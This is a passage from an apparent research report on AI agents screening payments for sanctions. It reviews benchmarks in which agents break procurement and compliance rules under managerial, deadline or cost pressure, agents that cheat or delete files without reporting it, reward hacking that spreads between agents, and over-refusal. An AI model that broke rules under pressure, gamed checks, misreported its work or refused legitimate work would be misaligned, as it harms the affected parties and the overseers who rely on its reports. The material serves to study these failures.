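The contract data has errors too. Gupta compared two official sources for 248 suppliers and found that they named substantially different parents in 18.5 percent of cases, even though both draw on the same registrations. Some disagreements came from recent takeovers, others from late updates or mistakes. The data also listed a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management entities. An automatic rule that caught such errors would also have removed real conglomerates such as Berkshire Hathaway, so Gupta checked the large corporate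 families by hand.

Still, most of the links without a shared word appear to be real. Gupta checked 794 of them against the parent companies' Exhibit 21 lists and confirmed 64 percent, compared with 0.16 percent when using a randomly chosen parent's list.

Linking companies too freely causes a different problem, because one false link merges two corporate families. When Gupta had software group the companies, it reconstructed only 16.6 percent of families exactly. In sanctions screening, a false link to a blocked parent could stop payments to a whole group of companies unrelated to it.

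### Reading ownership from documents

In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) built an agent that searches for evidence in the way Gupta recommends. They turned seven million records from the Swiss commercial gazette into a network of companies, people and events, and had GPT-4o mini search it with tools. On 60 questions with verified answers, the agent scored 0.83 out of 1 for correctness, while the best system that searched the gazette's notices as plain text scored 0.26. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with human scores in a check of 40 answers.

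The agent retrieved evidence that overlapped with the right answer in 95 percent of cases, but it also gave a substantially correct answer in only 80 percent. In about one case in seven, it therefore had relevant evidence but failed to use it properly. Building the network was harder still. In 120 notices that the researchers checked by hand, the model found 96 percent of the people named in the free text and 65 percent of the companies, but correctly linked only 48 percent of them to their roles, such as liquidator or creditor. The test did not measure whether the agent could work out shareholdings.

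Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, extracted ownership links, supply links and partnerships from the archived websites of semiconductor companies. Of the relationships GPT-4o mini reported, 88 percent were correct, and it found 70 percent of those that human readers had marked. When it also had to give the type and direction, it found 65 percent. Köse and colleagues do not give separate error rates for ownership. A company that wants to conceal its owner is also unlikely to name them on its website.

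Such gaps compound along a chain of ownership. If a method finds 70 percent of links and its misses are independent, it will find all three links in a three-step chain only about a third of the time.

The calculation is easy once the links and percentages are known. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) does a similar calculation with two logical rules. It traces one person's control, whereas OFAC adds up the stakes of all blocked owners.

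Polovnikov and colleagues' algorithm ranked the correct parent first for 96 percent of the subsidiaries they could trace. Counting the 355 untraceable links as failures lowers the rate to about 71 percent. The algorithm can suggest likely parents, but it cannot apply the 50 Percent Rule because it multiplies ownership stakes down the chain.

### Owners who leave no trace

Some hidden owners cannot be found from the network around a company, however good the software. In *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, Bingham (2026) removed 84,172 links between companies and their beneficial owners from the leaked offshore database, then tested whether software could restore them from the remaining directors, addresses and agents. Each test paired the true owner with a decoy who had a similar number of remaining links, and measured how often the true owner scored higher, which would happen half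 the time by guessing.

Bingham proves that methods using only the pattern of connections in a network cannot beat guessing for some owners. These methods must give the same score to any two people in equivalent positions in the network. All owners with no remaining links are in equivalent positions, so their scores tie. These owners made up 20.6 percent of the total, and every method Bingham tried, including a trained neural network, scored exactly 50 percent on them. A simple measure of closeness in the network scored 56 percent for owners with one remaining link and 95.5 percent for those with more than 40.

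A badly designed test can hide this limit. When Bingham chose decoys from people connected to the company, the software learned to pick whoever had no connection to it. Its score rose from 58 to 99 percent, although it had learned nothing about ownership.

The proof does not cover names or outside documents, so an agent could still look an owner up elsewhere. But 94.6 percent of the owners without links had names that appeared nowhere else in the leaks. Bingham concludes that identifying owners on a large scale will require public ownership registers rather than better inference from leaks.

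The intermediaries are much easier to see. The busiest 1 percent accounted for 62.7 percent of incorporation links, and a single address could connect about 37,000 entries. An agent could flag every company that uses these intermediaries, but doing so would probably stop many customers with no connection to sanctions.

### A chain with two gaps

Suppose an agent is checking a supplier, C. Company A owns 40 percent of C, an offshore company, V, owns 30 percent, and an investor who is not blocked owns the other 30 percent. According to a filing from two years ago, a blocked man owned 49 percent of A, and a partner who is not blocked owned 51 percent. The agent cannot find out who owns V.

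Under the 50 Percent Rule, A's stake in C counts only if A is itself blocked, and the same is true of V's.

| Is A blocked now? | Is V blocked? | Blocked share of C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | C is not blocked |
| No | Yes | 30% | C is not blocked |
| Yes | No | 40% | C is not blocked |
| Yes | Yes | 70% | C is blocked |

The blocked man needs only one more percentage point to make A blocked, so the old filing is weak evidence. But the agent can clear C under the ownership rule by filling either gap. If a current filing shows that A's ownership has not changed, blocked persons own at most 30 percent of C, whoever owns V. If V is not blocked, they own at most 40 percent. The agent should start with whichever question is easier to answer, probably the one about A.

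If neither search succeeds, the probability that C is blocked depends on how the two gaps are related. Suppose A has a 20 percent chance of being blocked and V has a 5 percent chance. If these are independent, the chance that C is blocked is 1 percent. But the blocked man may also own V, having divided his holdings to hide them. If V is blocked only when A is, the chance that C is blocked rises to 5 percent. With the earlier costs, including $500 for a wrongful block, the agent should escalate at 1 percent but block at 5 percent, unless it can ask for documents first at little cost.

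Further searches could identify A's current registered shareholders and perhaps V's. Older filings could show whether the blocked man once held more than 49 percent and when he sold, which matters because OFAC does not recognise some sales. The supplier could provide a share ledger or an ownership certificate.

None of these documents would rule out that A's majority partner or V's registered owner is holding shares for the blocked man. IPI Partners obtained written assurances about its investor, and OFAC still penalised it. More searching also cannot settle whether OFAC would find that the man has some other interest in C's property. At that point, the agent should escalate the case and list what it searched and which missing facts would change the result.

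### What a full test would need

No public benchmark appears to test an agent on the 50 Percent Rule from start to finish. Smith and colleagues compare only pairs of records and exclude deliberate evasion. Gupta's benchmark includes parent companies but not ownership percentages, and the Swiss questions do not test shareholdings.

A full test would need companies whose true owners the testers know. Testers often can't find out who the hidden owners of real companies are, so they would probably have to invent companies, as Huyut invented bank customers, and give the agent only part of the records. Each record and sanctions listing would need a date, since the right answer can change when someone sells shares or OFAC adds a name. The cases should include long ownership chains, companies with several blocked owners who each hold a small stake, companies that own each other, and holdings just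 above and below 50 percent.

The innocent companies in a sanctions test would have to look like the blocked ones. In an early version of Gupta's benchmark, a model appeared to do very well on pairs without a shared word, but it had only learned that parent companies lacked addresses. The test would have the same flaw if all its blocked companies used offshore trusts and none of its innocent ones did.

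Some test cases should have records that are insufficient for a decision, so that the right response is to ask or escalate. The testers should also score the search, the extraction of stakes, the calculation and the final decision separately, because each kind of error needs a different fix. If an agent finds every owner but multiplies their stakes, a few lines of code can correct it. If it calculates correctly but finds only half the owners, it needs better records or a better search.

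## Experiments on whether agents follow rules, refuse or ask

An agent that matches names well and can trace owners may still pay a blocked supplier because its user is in a hurry. It may also turn away an innocent supplier because refusing looks safe. Researchers have studied the first failure by giving agents ordinary office work where the easiest way to finish breaks a rule. They have mostly studied needless refusal separately, in conversations with chatbots. None of the experiments concerns sanctions, so how far their results apply to sanctions depends on how each experiment worked.

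### Ordinary requests that can break the law

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as assistants at organisations in the European Union. The researchers wrote 60 requests, expanded to 600 by rewording, on data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. No user asked for anything illegal, but an agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. The agent acted by calling software tools, and a program compared the values the agent entered with a list based on EU law. One unlawful value made the whole attempt count as illegal.

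Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, acting lawfully in 55.3 percent of attempts. GPT-4.1 scored 49.5 percent and Qwen3 14B came last with 38.1 percent. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 52.7 percent and beat two larger versions, so larger models were not reliably better. The confidence intervals extend about nine points either way, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

The researchers then gave Gemini the text of the relevant EU articles and told it to comply. Its score barely changed. They tried this with only one model, and the uncertainty was wide, but the result suggests that firms may gain little compliance by pasting OFAC's regulations into an agent's instructions.

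The scores leave out every attempt in which the model did not call the necessary tool, so an agent that refused or stopped to ask a question would not have been counted. In the worst category, only about 30 percent of attempts remained. The 55.3 percent is therefore the share of lawful actions among attempts in which the agent acted, and it does not measure whether the agent knew when to refuse or ask.

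### Fines, managers and deadlines

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested what makes an agent abandon a rule. Twelve models each played a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend a supplier of printer toner. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered in two or three days, while two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800 and needed at least a week. The agent also received a note from the legal department about a state regulation on such purchases. The researchers ran each combination of model and conditions 25 times.

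When the note required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000 and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96 and 83 percent of trials. Without any note, the models chose a certified supplier at most 8 percent of the time. This one clear sentence had a far larger effect than the pages of EU law given to Gemini, which had almost none. The tasks differ, but a likely reason is that the sentence specified the required action, while Gemini had to work it out from the articles. A firm would do better to write "hold the payment if a listed person owns any part of the supplier and the percentage is unknown" than to supply the regulation.

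The results were much worse when the note mentioned only that a regulation existed and that the legal department wanted people to be aware of it. The table shows how further messages changed compliance with this vaguer note. The figures are averages across the twelve models, calculated from the published results. The right-hand column shows results for a version of the note that also mentioned a $2,400 fine and an audit that was "unlikely but possible".

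| Added message | No fine in the note | Small fine in the note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 45% |
| Another office was fined | 92% | 80% |
| Another office escaped an audit | 52% | 30% |
| The user has a tight budget | 51% | 25% |
| A manager authorises any supplier | 17% | 25% |
| The board puts cost first | 5% | 5% |
| The certified suppliers are too slow | 11% | 1% |

The vaguer note did not specify what the regulation required, so an agent that chose an uncertified supplier had not clearly broken it. Okamoto and colleagues report that overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models, but those figures include results from notes that described the rule as optional. With the mandatory wording alone, the models' averages ranged from 77 to 100 percent.

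Mentioning a small fine could reduce compliance even when the rule was mandatory. Compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 percent for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100 percent. The certified supplier cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest one, but the expected fine was only about $480 if "unlikely" meant a one-in-five chance of an audit. Some models treated the fine as a price worth paying. When the fine was large and an audit was likely, Gemini and Gemma both returned to 100 percent.

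This experiment suggests that a bank should itself calculate the thresholds for clearing and escalating alerts, and give the agent only the resulting instruction. If the agent is also told that OFAC rarely publishes penalties for blameless errors about ownership, it may conclude that paying a blocked supplier is worth the risk.

Small changes in wording also mattered. When the note mentioned no fine, Grok 4.1 Fast always chose a certified supplier if the regulation "expects" companies to use one, but only 8 percent of the time if it "recommends" this. OFAC phrases much of its guidance as recommendations, including the review of suspicious transfers in its 2026 advisory, even though liability for sanctions violations is strict. A firm should therefore decide which recommendations it will follow and make those mandatory.

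The manager wrote that the agent could use whichever supplier made most sense and promised to handle any compliance questions. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time without this message, but never with it when the note mentioned no fine. The board's policy let agents ignore fines that were expected to cost less than compliance. Even when a likely audit and a $7,200 fine made the certified supplier cheaper overall, so that the policy no longer justified breaking the rule, the agents complied only 29 percent of the time on average.

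This applies fairly directly to sanctions. The importer's manager wants the furniture and so has reason to hope that the Cypriot company is not blocked. But no manager can authorise a payment to a blocked person, because that requires a licence from OFAC. Payment software can enforce this by not releasing a held payment until a licence or a completed review is on file, whatever anyone tells the agent.

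The deadline result is harder to interpret. The user wrote that both certified suppliers would take too long, so no supplier on the list satisfied both the user and the regulation. A sensible agent might have declined to choose and asked for other suppliers, but the researchers excluded answers that named no supplier. Still, at least 15 of the 25 answers in each condition named a supplier, and with the small fine, ten of the twelve models never named a certified one. A payment agent faces the same conflict when a shipment is late, and the importer may have no other supplier to offer.

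### Instructions and second looks

Okamoto and colleagues tried adding a sentence that told the agents to follow all laws "regardless of user request". Across nine kinds of user pressure, the sentence raised Grok's compliance by an average of 76 percentage points, but GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. Under the deadline with a small fine, Qwen reached 100 percent compliance and three models remained at zero. A firm therefore cannot know how much such a sentence will help without testing it on the model it plans to use.

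Agents that had made the right choice often gave it up when the user replied that a manager wanted the cheapest option. With a small fine and no protective sentence, eight of the nine models with results stayed with the certified supplier no more than 15 percent of the time. Adding the protective sentence raised that rate from 14 to 92 percent for GPT-OSS and from 0 to 25 percent for DeepSeek. An importer who argues with an agent about a held payment may therefore get it released even if the agent was right to hold it.

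Challenges can also correct mistakes, more reliably when they are specific. When an agent had chosen an uncertified supplier and the user simply asked it to double-check, it switched to a certified one in 0 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the user pointed out that the regulation required certification, it switched in 67 to 100 percent. A supervisor or second AI agent reviewing a clearance should therefore name the missing fact, such as the shareholder's date of birth, instead of asking whether the first agent is sure.

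In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the agent's written answer mentioned the regulation or its enforcement, so a program could search for such mentions and send those answers to a human before any money moved. In the other 4 percent, the answer gave only reasons such as price or delivery time. These made up 7.4 percent of Mistral Small's violations and 1.6 percent of Llama 4 Maverick's, although the two models complied about equally often.

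Higher stakes did not reliably make the agents more careful. When the researchers tested four of the models on purchases of safety equipment, such as hard hats and fire extinguishers, compliance usually stayed within eight points of the rate for routine supplies. A firm should not assume that an agent will become stricter by itself when a regulation concerns terrorism rather than routine supplies.

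### Finishing the task or following the procedure

Choosing a supplier takes one step, but a payment agent may have to check records, get approval and keep a log before it sends anything. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, which tests agents on such procedures. AI models turned privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and computer security standards into 847 rules, and generated 4,128 scenarios with simulated databases and file systems. A senior person with an urgent deadline put the agents under pressure as they worked. An automated auditor then checked the record of everything they did.

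The benchmark scores success and compliance separately. The success rate is the share of tasks the agents finished. The compliance rate is 1 minus the average share of applicable rules they broke, with serious rules weighted more heavily. A compliance rate of 35 percent does not mean that 35 percent of tasks were free of violations. The table shows results for six of the twelve models, all working in teams in AutoGen, a system where a coordinating agent hands out parts of the task.

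| Model | Tasks finished | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini-3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| Claude-3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude-3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3% | 18.2% |

Without pressure, compliance was above 94 percent for all six models tested this way. An instruction from a senior person lowered it by 49 percentage points on average, vague instructions by 38, urgency by 35 and an emotional appeal by 29. Under authority alone, GPT-5 fell from 99.1 to 40.2 percent, while Claude-3.5 fell from 99.2 to 78.5. In the toner experiment, by contrast, a deadline lowered compliance the most. The difference may come from the wording of the messages, so a bank would need to test its own agent on the messages it is likely to receive.

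How the agents were organized mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o had a compliance rate of 38.5 percent as a team of agents in AutoGen, but 72.1 percent as a single agent that alternated between reasoning and acting. The single agent finished fewer tasks, 88.5 percent compared with 96.8 percent in AutoGen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent in a team focuses on its own part and none keeps track of the whole procedure. They did not test that explanation separately, but something similar happened in the American Express case, when one employee lifted a suspension that another had imposed for sanctions reasons.

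In financial scenarios under heavy pressure, compliance ranged from 12 to 40 percent across five models. Finance is the benchmark's closest field to sanctions, although the published rule sources are mainly about privacy and security. AI models wrote the scenarios, so some may be unrealistic. The low scores are better evidence that pressure can make agents skip procedures than of how often a bank's agent would do so.

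### Agents that cheat, and agents that copy

Developers have released better models since, and these differ greatly in how often they take forbidden shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

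The two Gemini models come from the same developer, so a firm cannot judge a model by who made it. Cheating here includes tampering with the score and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

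An agent with a queue of alerts could do something similar by marking difficult cases as cleared so that the queue looks empty. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that cheating, a word AISI uses without implying an intention to deceive, can mislead users when success is hard to verify. Wrong clearances are very hard to verify. But Gray Swan's test does not involve sanctions, and a model that rarely cheats may still misread an ownership chain.

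Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, and 34 percent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing.

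This adds to the danger of letting screening agents treat earlier clearances as precedents. If one agent wrongly clears a family trust to save time, and a supervisor reverses the decision but leaves the file visible, other agents may still copy the original decision. A bank can limit this risk by showing agents only precedents that a person has checked.

### Refusing, abstaining and asking

None of the experiments above would reveal an agent that stops too many lawful payments. The toner study does hint at excessive caution. When the note described the rule as optional and mentioned a small fine, Mistral Small still chose a certified supplier in 83 percent of trials and GPT-OSS in 74 percent. In those trials, they spent at least $2,400 extra to avoid an expected cost of about $480. However, that money came from the agent's own company, whereas a needless sanctions refusal also deprives the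 supplier of a sale.

The first tests of over-refusal used questions that only sound dangerous. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer program, and one version of Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. Newer safeguards can be far more precise. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added filters to an Anthropic model to block help with weapons. In an automated test, the filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

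An increase of that size would mean 380 extra refusals among 100,000 payments. A sanctions agent's refusals would mostly affect people with Arabic, Russian or Iranian names, just as a chemical weapons filter mostly affects people who ask about chemistry. A bank could therefore report an overall refusal rate well below 1 percent while refusing a large proportion of the customers who have the same name as a listed person.

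These tests also assume that the agent refuses the person it is talking to, who can rephrase the question or use another chatbot. The Cypriot supplier never speaks to the importer's agent, may not learn why the payment stopped, and cannot offer the birth certificate that would settle the matter. As in a test of ownership tracing, testers would need innocent cases that look like the blocked ones, but they would also have to count the innocent supplier's loss.

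Agents can avoid both errors by recognising that they don't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no known answer, missing details or false premises. Models with further training for reasoning were on average 24 percent worse at abstaining. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem. Newer models can abstain if the task offers "ambiguous" as an answer, as the commercial models did with names from the Mongol world. In the toner study, which offered no such answer, the share of answers that named no supplier ranged from 0.2 percent for Gemma to 12.7 percent for Nemotron 3 Super.

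An agent that decides to ask must also choose the right question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact and had them choose which fact to ask for. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. An agent that finds two gaps in an ownership chain faces a similar choice. If it asks about an investor whose stake cannot change the result, it delays the payment without getting information that helps it decide.

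The benchmark also supplied true answers, which a payment agent can't count on when the importer and the supplier both want the payment to go through. The agent should therefore ask for something it can check, such as a dated share register, and its instructions should specify which documents are enough.

### What training rewards

Models guess partly because of how developers score them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that has any chance of being right then gains by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks work this way and propose deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model that is right with probability p expects

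p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, an error costs 9 points and the model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure.

OpenAI illustrated the effect in 2025 with two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of them, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. A score that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini slightly higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

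Sanctions decisions call for far larger deductions for wrong answers than ordinary tests do. In the earlier example, a bank should clear an alert without review only if the chance of a true match is below 1 in 6,000. To train a model to behave this way, a scoring rule that gave one point for each correct clearance would have to deduct 5,999 for each wrong one. A model trained on ordinary questions has not learned this threshold, so the bank must enforce it outside the model.

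Training can also push in the opposite direction. If developers punish every answer that might help a wrongdoer but never punish refusals, the model does best by refusing whenever it sees any risk. A bank that loses nothing by blocking an innocent customer has the same incentive. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training to reward the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, instead of teaching the model to either comply fully or refuse. The equivalent for a payment agent would be a reward for holding the money and requesting a missing document.

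Developers now tell their models in writing to avoid needless refusals. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that unhelpful answers have drawbacks and are never automatically safe. It criticises refusals that cite possible but very unlikely harms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks its models to assume good intentions where they reasonably can, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the drawbacks of asking.

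Both documents mainly serve the person giving instructions, within limits that protect others. Assuming good intentions is sensible for ordinary questions, since most people who ask about poisons mean no harm. A sanctions agent also deals mostly with innocent people, but the user's good faith is no defence if the money goes to a blocked person. A grader who reads only the conversation will notice an importer who complains about a delay but not a supplier who loses a contract. Firms that adapt a general model will have to include the supplier's interest in their instructions and tests.

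### When models read the same rule differently

Even a well-behaved agent has to decide what a vague rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4 plays an elevator operator bound by Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. The model had been told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later reasoned that keeping them there might do more harm than good, and released them.

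The researchers measured such differences of interpretation with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Five open models judged whether chatbot answers complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The disagreement rate was over 85 percent for a rule about equality and fair treatment and for another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

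To compare degrees of disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how evenly the judgments are divided. If P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y, the disagreement is

D = −Σ P(y)·log P(y).

With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement by using methods of interpretation that judges often follow, such as textualism, which keeps close to the words, or purposivism, which looks to what the law is meant to achieve. For the five rules with the most disagreement, they told all the models to use the same method, chosen from twelve, and repeated this on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest for each rule when no method was prescribed. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions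 about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

Their second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model interpreted it in twelve ways, and another revised the wording to bring those interpretations closer together. This also made judgments significantly more consistent. A bank can do the same with its own screening policy, for example by replacing "close associate" with a list of relationships. But if its policy defines an interest in property more narrowly than OFAC does, the bank remains liable under OFAC's definition.

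Models can also all agree and be wrong. All five models tended to read rules broadly when nobody told them how to read them. If they did the same with "any interest, direct or indirect", they might all treat every trust set up by a listed man's relative as blocked. If they were told to read narrowly, they might all clear the trust behind GVA Capital's investor. Davis Polk and OFAC disagree about how broadly to read the phrase, so the firm's lawyers should choose the method of interpretation. The firm can then run several models on each case and send a lawyer the cases where their readings still differ, but lawyers also need to check some of the cases on which every model agrees.

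## Court records, surveys and trade data on false alerts and de-risking

An agent that reads a sanctions rule too broadly blocks people who have done nothing wrong. OFAC's enforcement releases cover the opposite mistake, allowing prohibited transactions, so evidence of harm to these people comes from a class action over false alerts, figures from European payment firms and studies of international trade. Each source shows part of the harm.

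### A car buyer with the wrong name

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. After they agreed a price, the dealership ran a credit check. The report on Ramirez, from TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit reporting agencies, carried an alert that his name matched a name in OFAC's database. The salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) recounts these events, as does the appeals court opinion that TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court.

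The credit report named the two listed men: Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. It also gave the customer's middle initial, L, and his birth year, 1976. Under the bank policy in Huyut's experiment, the conflicting birth dates alone would have let a level-1 reviewer clear the alert. The salesman refused to check further, and Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name about an hour later.

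Removing the alert took longer. The Treasury referred Ramirez to TransUnion, whose staff repeatedly told him there was no alert on his report. TransUnion then sent him a copy of the report that omitted the alert. The next day, it sent a separate letter telling him his name was a potential match, without explaining how to dispute this. Ramirez cancelled a family holiday in Mexico and consulted a lawyer. In March he wrote to TransUnion on the lawyer's advice, and the company removed the alert.

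TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002. A vendor's software compared only first and last names, although TransUnion used at least one more identifier to match other information, such as tax liens. In 2005, another car buyer, Sandra Cortez, sued the company. The software had matched Cortez, born in 1944, with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. An appeals court upheld the result in August 2010 and called the failure to compare birth dates "reprehensible".

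Two months later, OFAC officials warned TransUnion in a letter that a product without rudimentary checks could "cause harm to innocent consumers". The company began to require exact matches and changed the word "match" to "potential match". It still did not compare birth dates when Ramirez tried to buy his car.

### When a false alert breaks the law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit reporting agencies to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Ramirez sued under it in 2012, for himself and 8,184 others who had received similar letters over seven months in 2011. The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully violated this duty and two duties to inform consumers. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. The appeals court reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, four times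 the statutory damages, cutting the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the accuracy rule and considered only who had standing, the right to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete harm. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 members of the class to potential creditors during the seven months. All nine justices accepted that these people had suffered a concrete harm. The majority compared the harm to defamation because TransUnion had told others that these people were potential terrorists or criminals, and it made no difference to the majority that the alerts said "potential".

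The other 6,332 people had the same alerts in TransUnion's internal files, but the company had not sent their reports to any creditor in that period. The court ruled five to four that these people could not sue for damages. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. In dissent, Justice Thomas argued that the violation of a person's own legal right had long been enough to sue. He added that TransUnion had sent out alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in just seven months, which put the rest at real risk.

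The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court. At the appeals court's rate of $4,921 per person, damages for 1,853 people would come to about $9.1 million.

A false positive can therefore be unlawful in itself, even when a firm produces it to help others obey sanctions law. But TransUnion's duty of accuracy came from a credit reporting statute, and a bank does not become a credit reporting agency by screening its own customers. A company whose AI agent sold alerts about named people to lenders and landlords would be much closer to TransUnion's position.

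The award also gives a rough estimate of what a wrongful refusal can cost a firm. Under the earlier cost rule, a firm that lost $5,000 for each innocent customer it blocked would block only when the chance of a true match was above 20 percent. Few wrongful refusals will cost that much, because most people never sue. The class included only people who had asked TransUnion for their own reports, and the plaintiffs presented no evidence that the 6,332 knew about their alerts.

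UC Berkeley (2021) argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that the alerts disproportionately affect people of colour, can be especially harmful to non-citizens and restrict essential purchases. Matching by name alone makes a disproportionate effect on people of colour likely, because people who share a listed person's name often share that person's language or national origin too.

### How many alerts are false

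After TransUnion began requiring exact names, its false-positive rate fell from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, according to the appeals court. Yet the court also noted that the company had no data showing that any of its matches was correct. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different measures:

- **False-positive rate:** the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who are not blocked.
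- **False share of alerts:** the number of false alerts divided by the number of all alerts.

TransUnion's 0.5 percent was presumably a share of consumers, while the share of its alerts that were false may have been 100 percent.

Companies that sell screening software often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. Facctum's *Sanctions Screening Accuracy Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 85 to 95 percent for name screening and labels it an "estimated range". Facctum's *AML False Positive Report* lists the same numbers under the heading "Verified Range" and explains that industry studies and regulatory discussions widely cite them. Signzy's *The Alert That Almost Got Closed* repeats the range and credits an unnamed 2026 benchmark whose description fits Facctum's report. It also cites unnamed vendors who describe thousands of false alerts for every valid one. That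 would put the false share above 99.9 percent, whereas a 95 percent share means 19 false alerts for each valid one.

None of these pages traces the range to a count of actual alerts. A single range couldn't describe every firm anyway, because the false share depends on how many customers are blocked. Let b be the share of customers who are blocked, d the share of those whom the software detects, and f the share of innocent customers it flags. Then

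false share = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

The invented bank has b = 0.02 percent, d = 95 percent and f = 2 percent, which gives a false share of 99 percent. If 200 of its 100,000 customers were blocked instead of 20, the same software would have a false share of 91 percent. A vendor can therefore report a lower false share because its clients have riskier customers, even if its software is no better.

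Better figures come from a 2022 European Commission study of euro instant payments. Payment firms reported that between 0.4 and 9.4 percent of cross-border instant payments raised an alert that the payer or payee might be on an EU sanctions list, compared with almost none of the ordinary transfers. As many as 99.8 percent of these alerts were false. Firms usually could not check an alert fast enough for an instant payment, so they refused the payment or sent it as an ordinary transfer. The Commission calculated that for each percentage point of payments rejected, about 150,000 payments did not arrive as intended. At that rate, 60,000 payments would be affected if every firm were at the bottom of the range, and 1.4 million if every firm were at the top.

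These figures are self-reported too, and the payment firms had an interest in lighter screening. The 99.8 percent is the upper end of what they reported, not an average, but it is close to the 98.7 percent in TikTok Pay's records. The common claim that more than 90 percent of alerts are false is therefore plausible and may often be too low, though the vendors who repeat it offer little evidence.

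### What false alerts cost to review

Evidence on review time is weaker. Facctum's false-positive report puts the average investigation at 20 to 60 minutes, based on "industry operational estimates". It also puts the volume at large banks above 10,000 alerts a day, but those come from transaction monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns of payments rather than listed names. To review 10,000 alerts a day, a bank would need over 400 full-time reviewers at 20 minutes per alert, or 1,250 at an hour each. Either many alerts take much less time or few banks get that many alerts.

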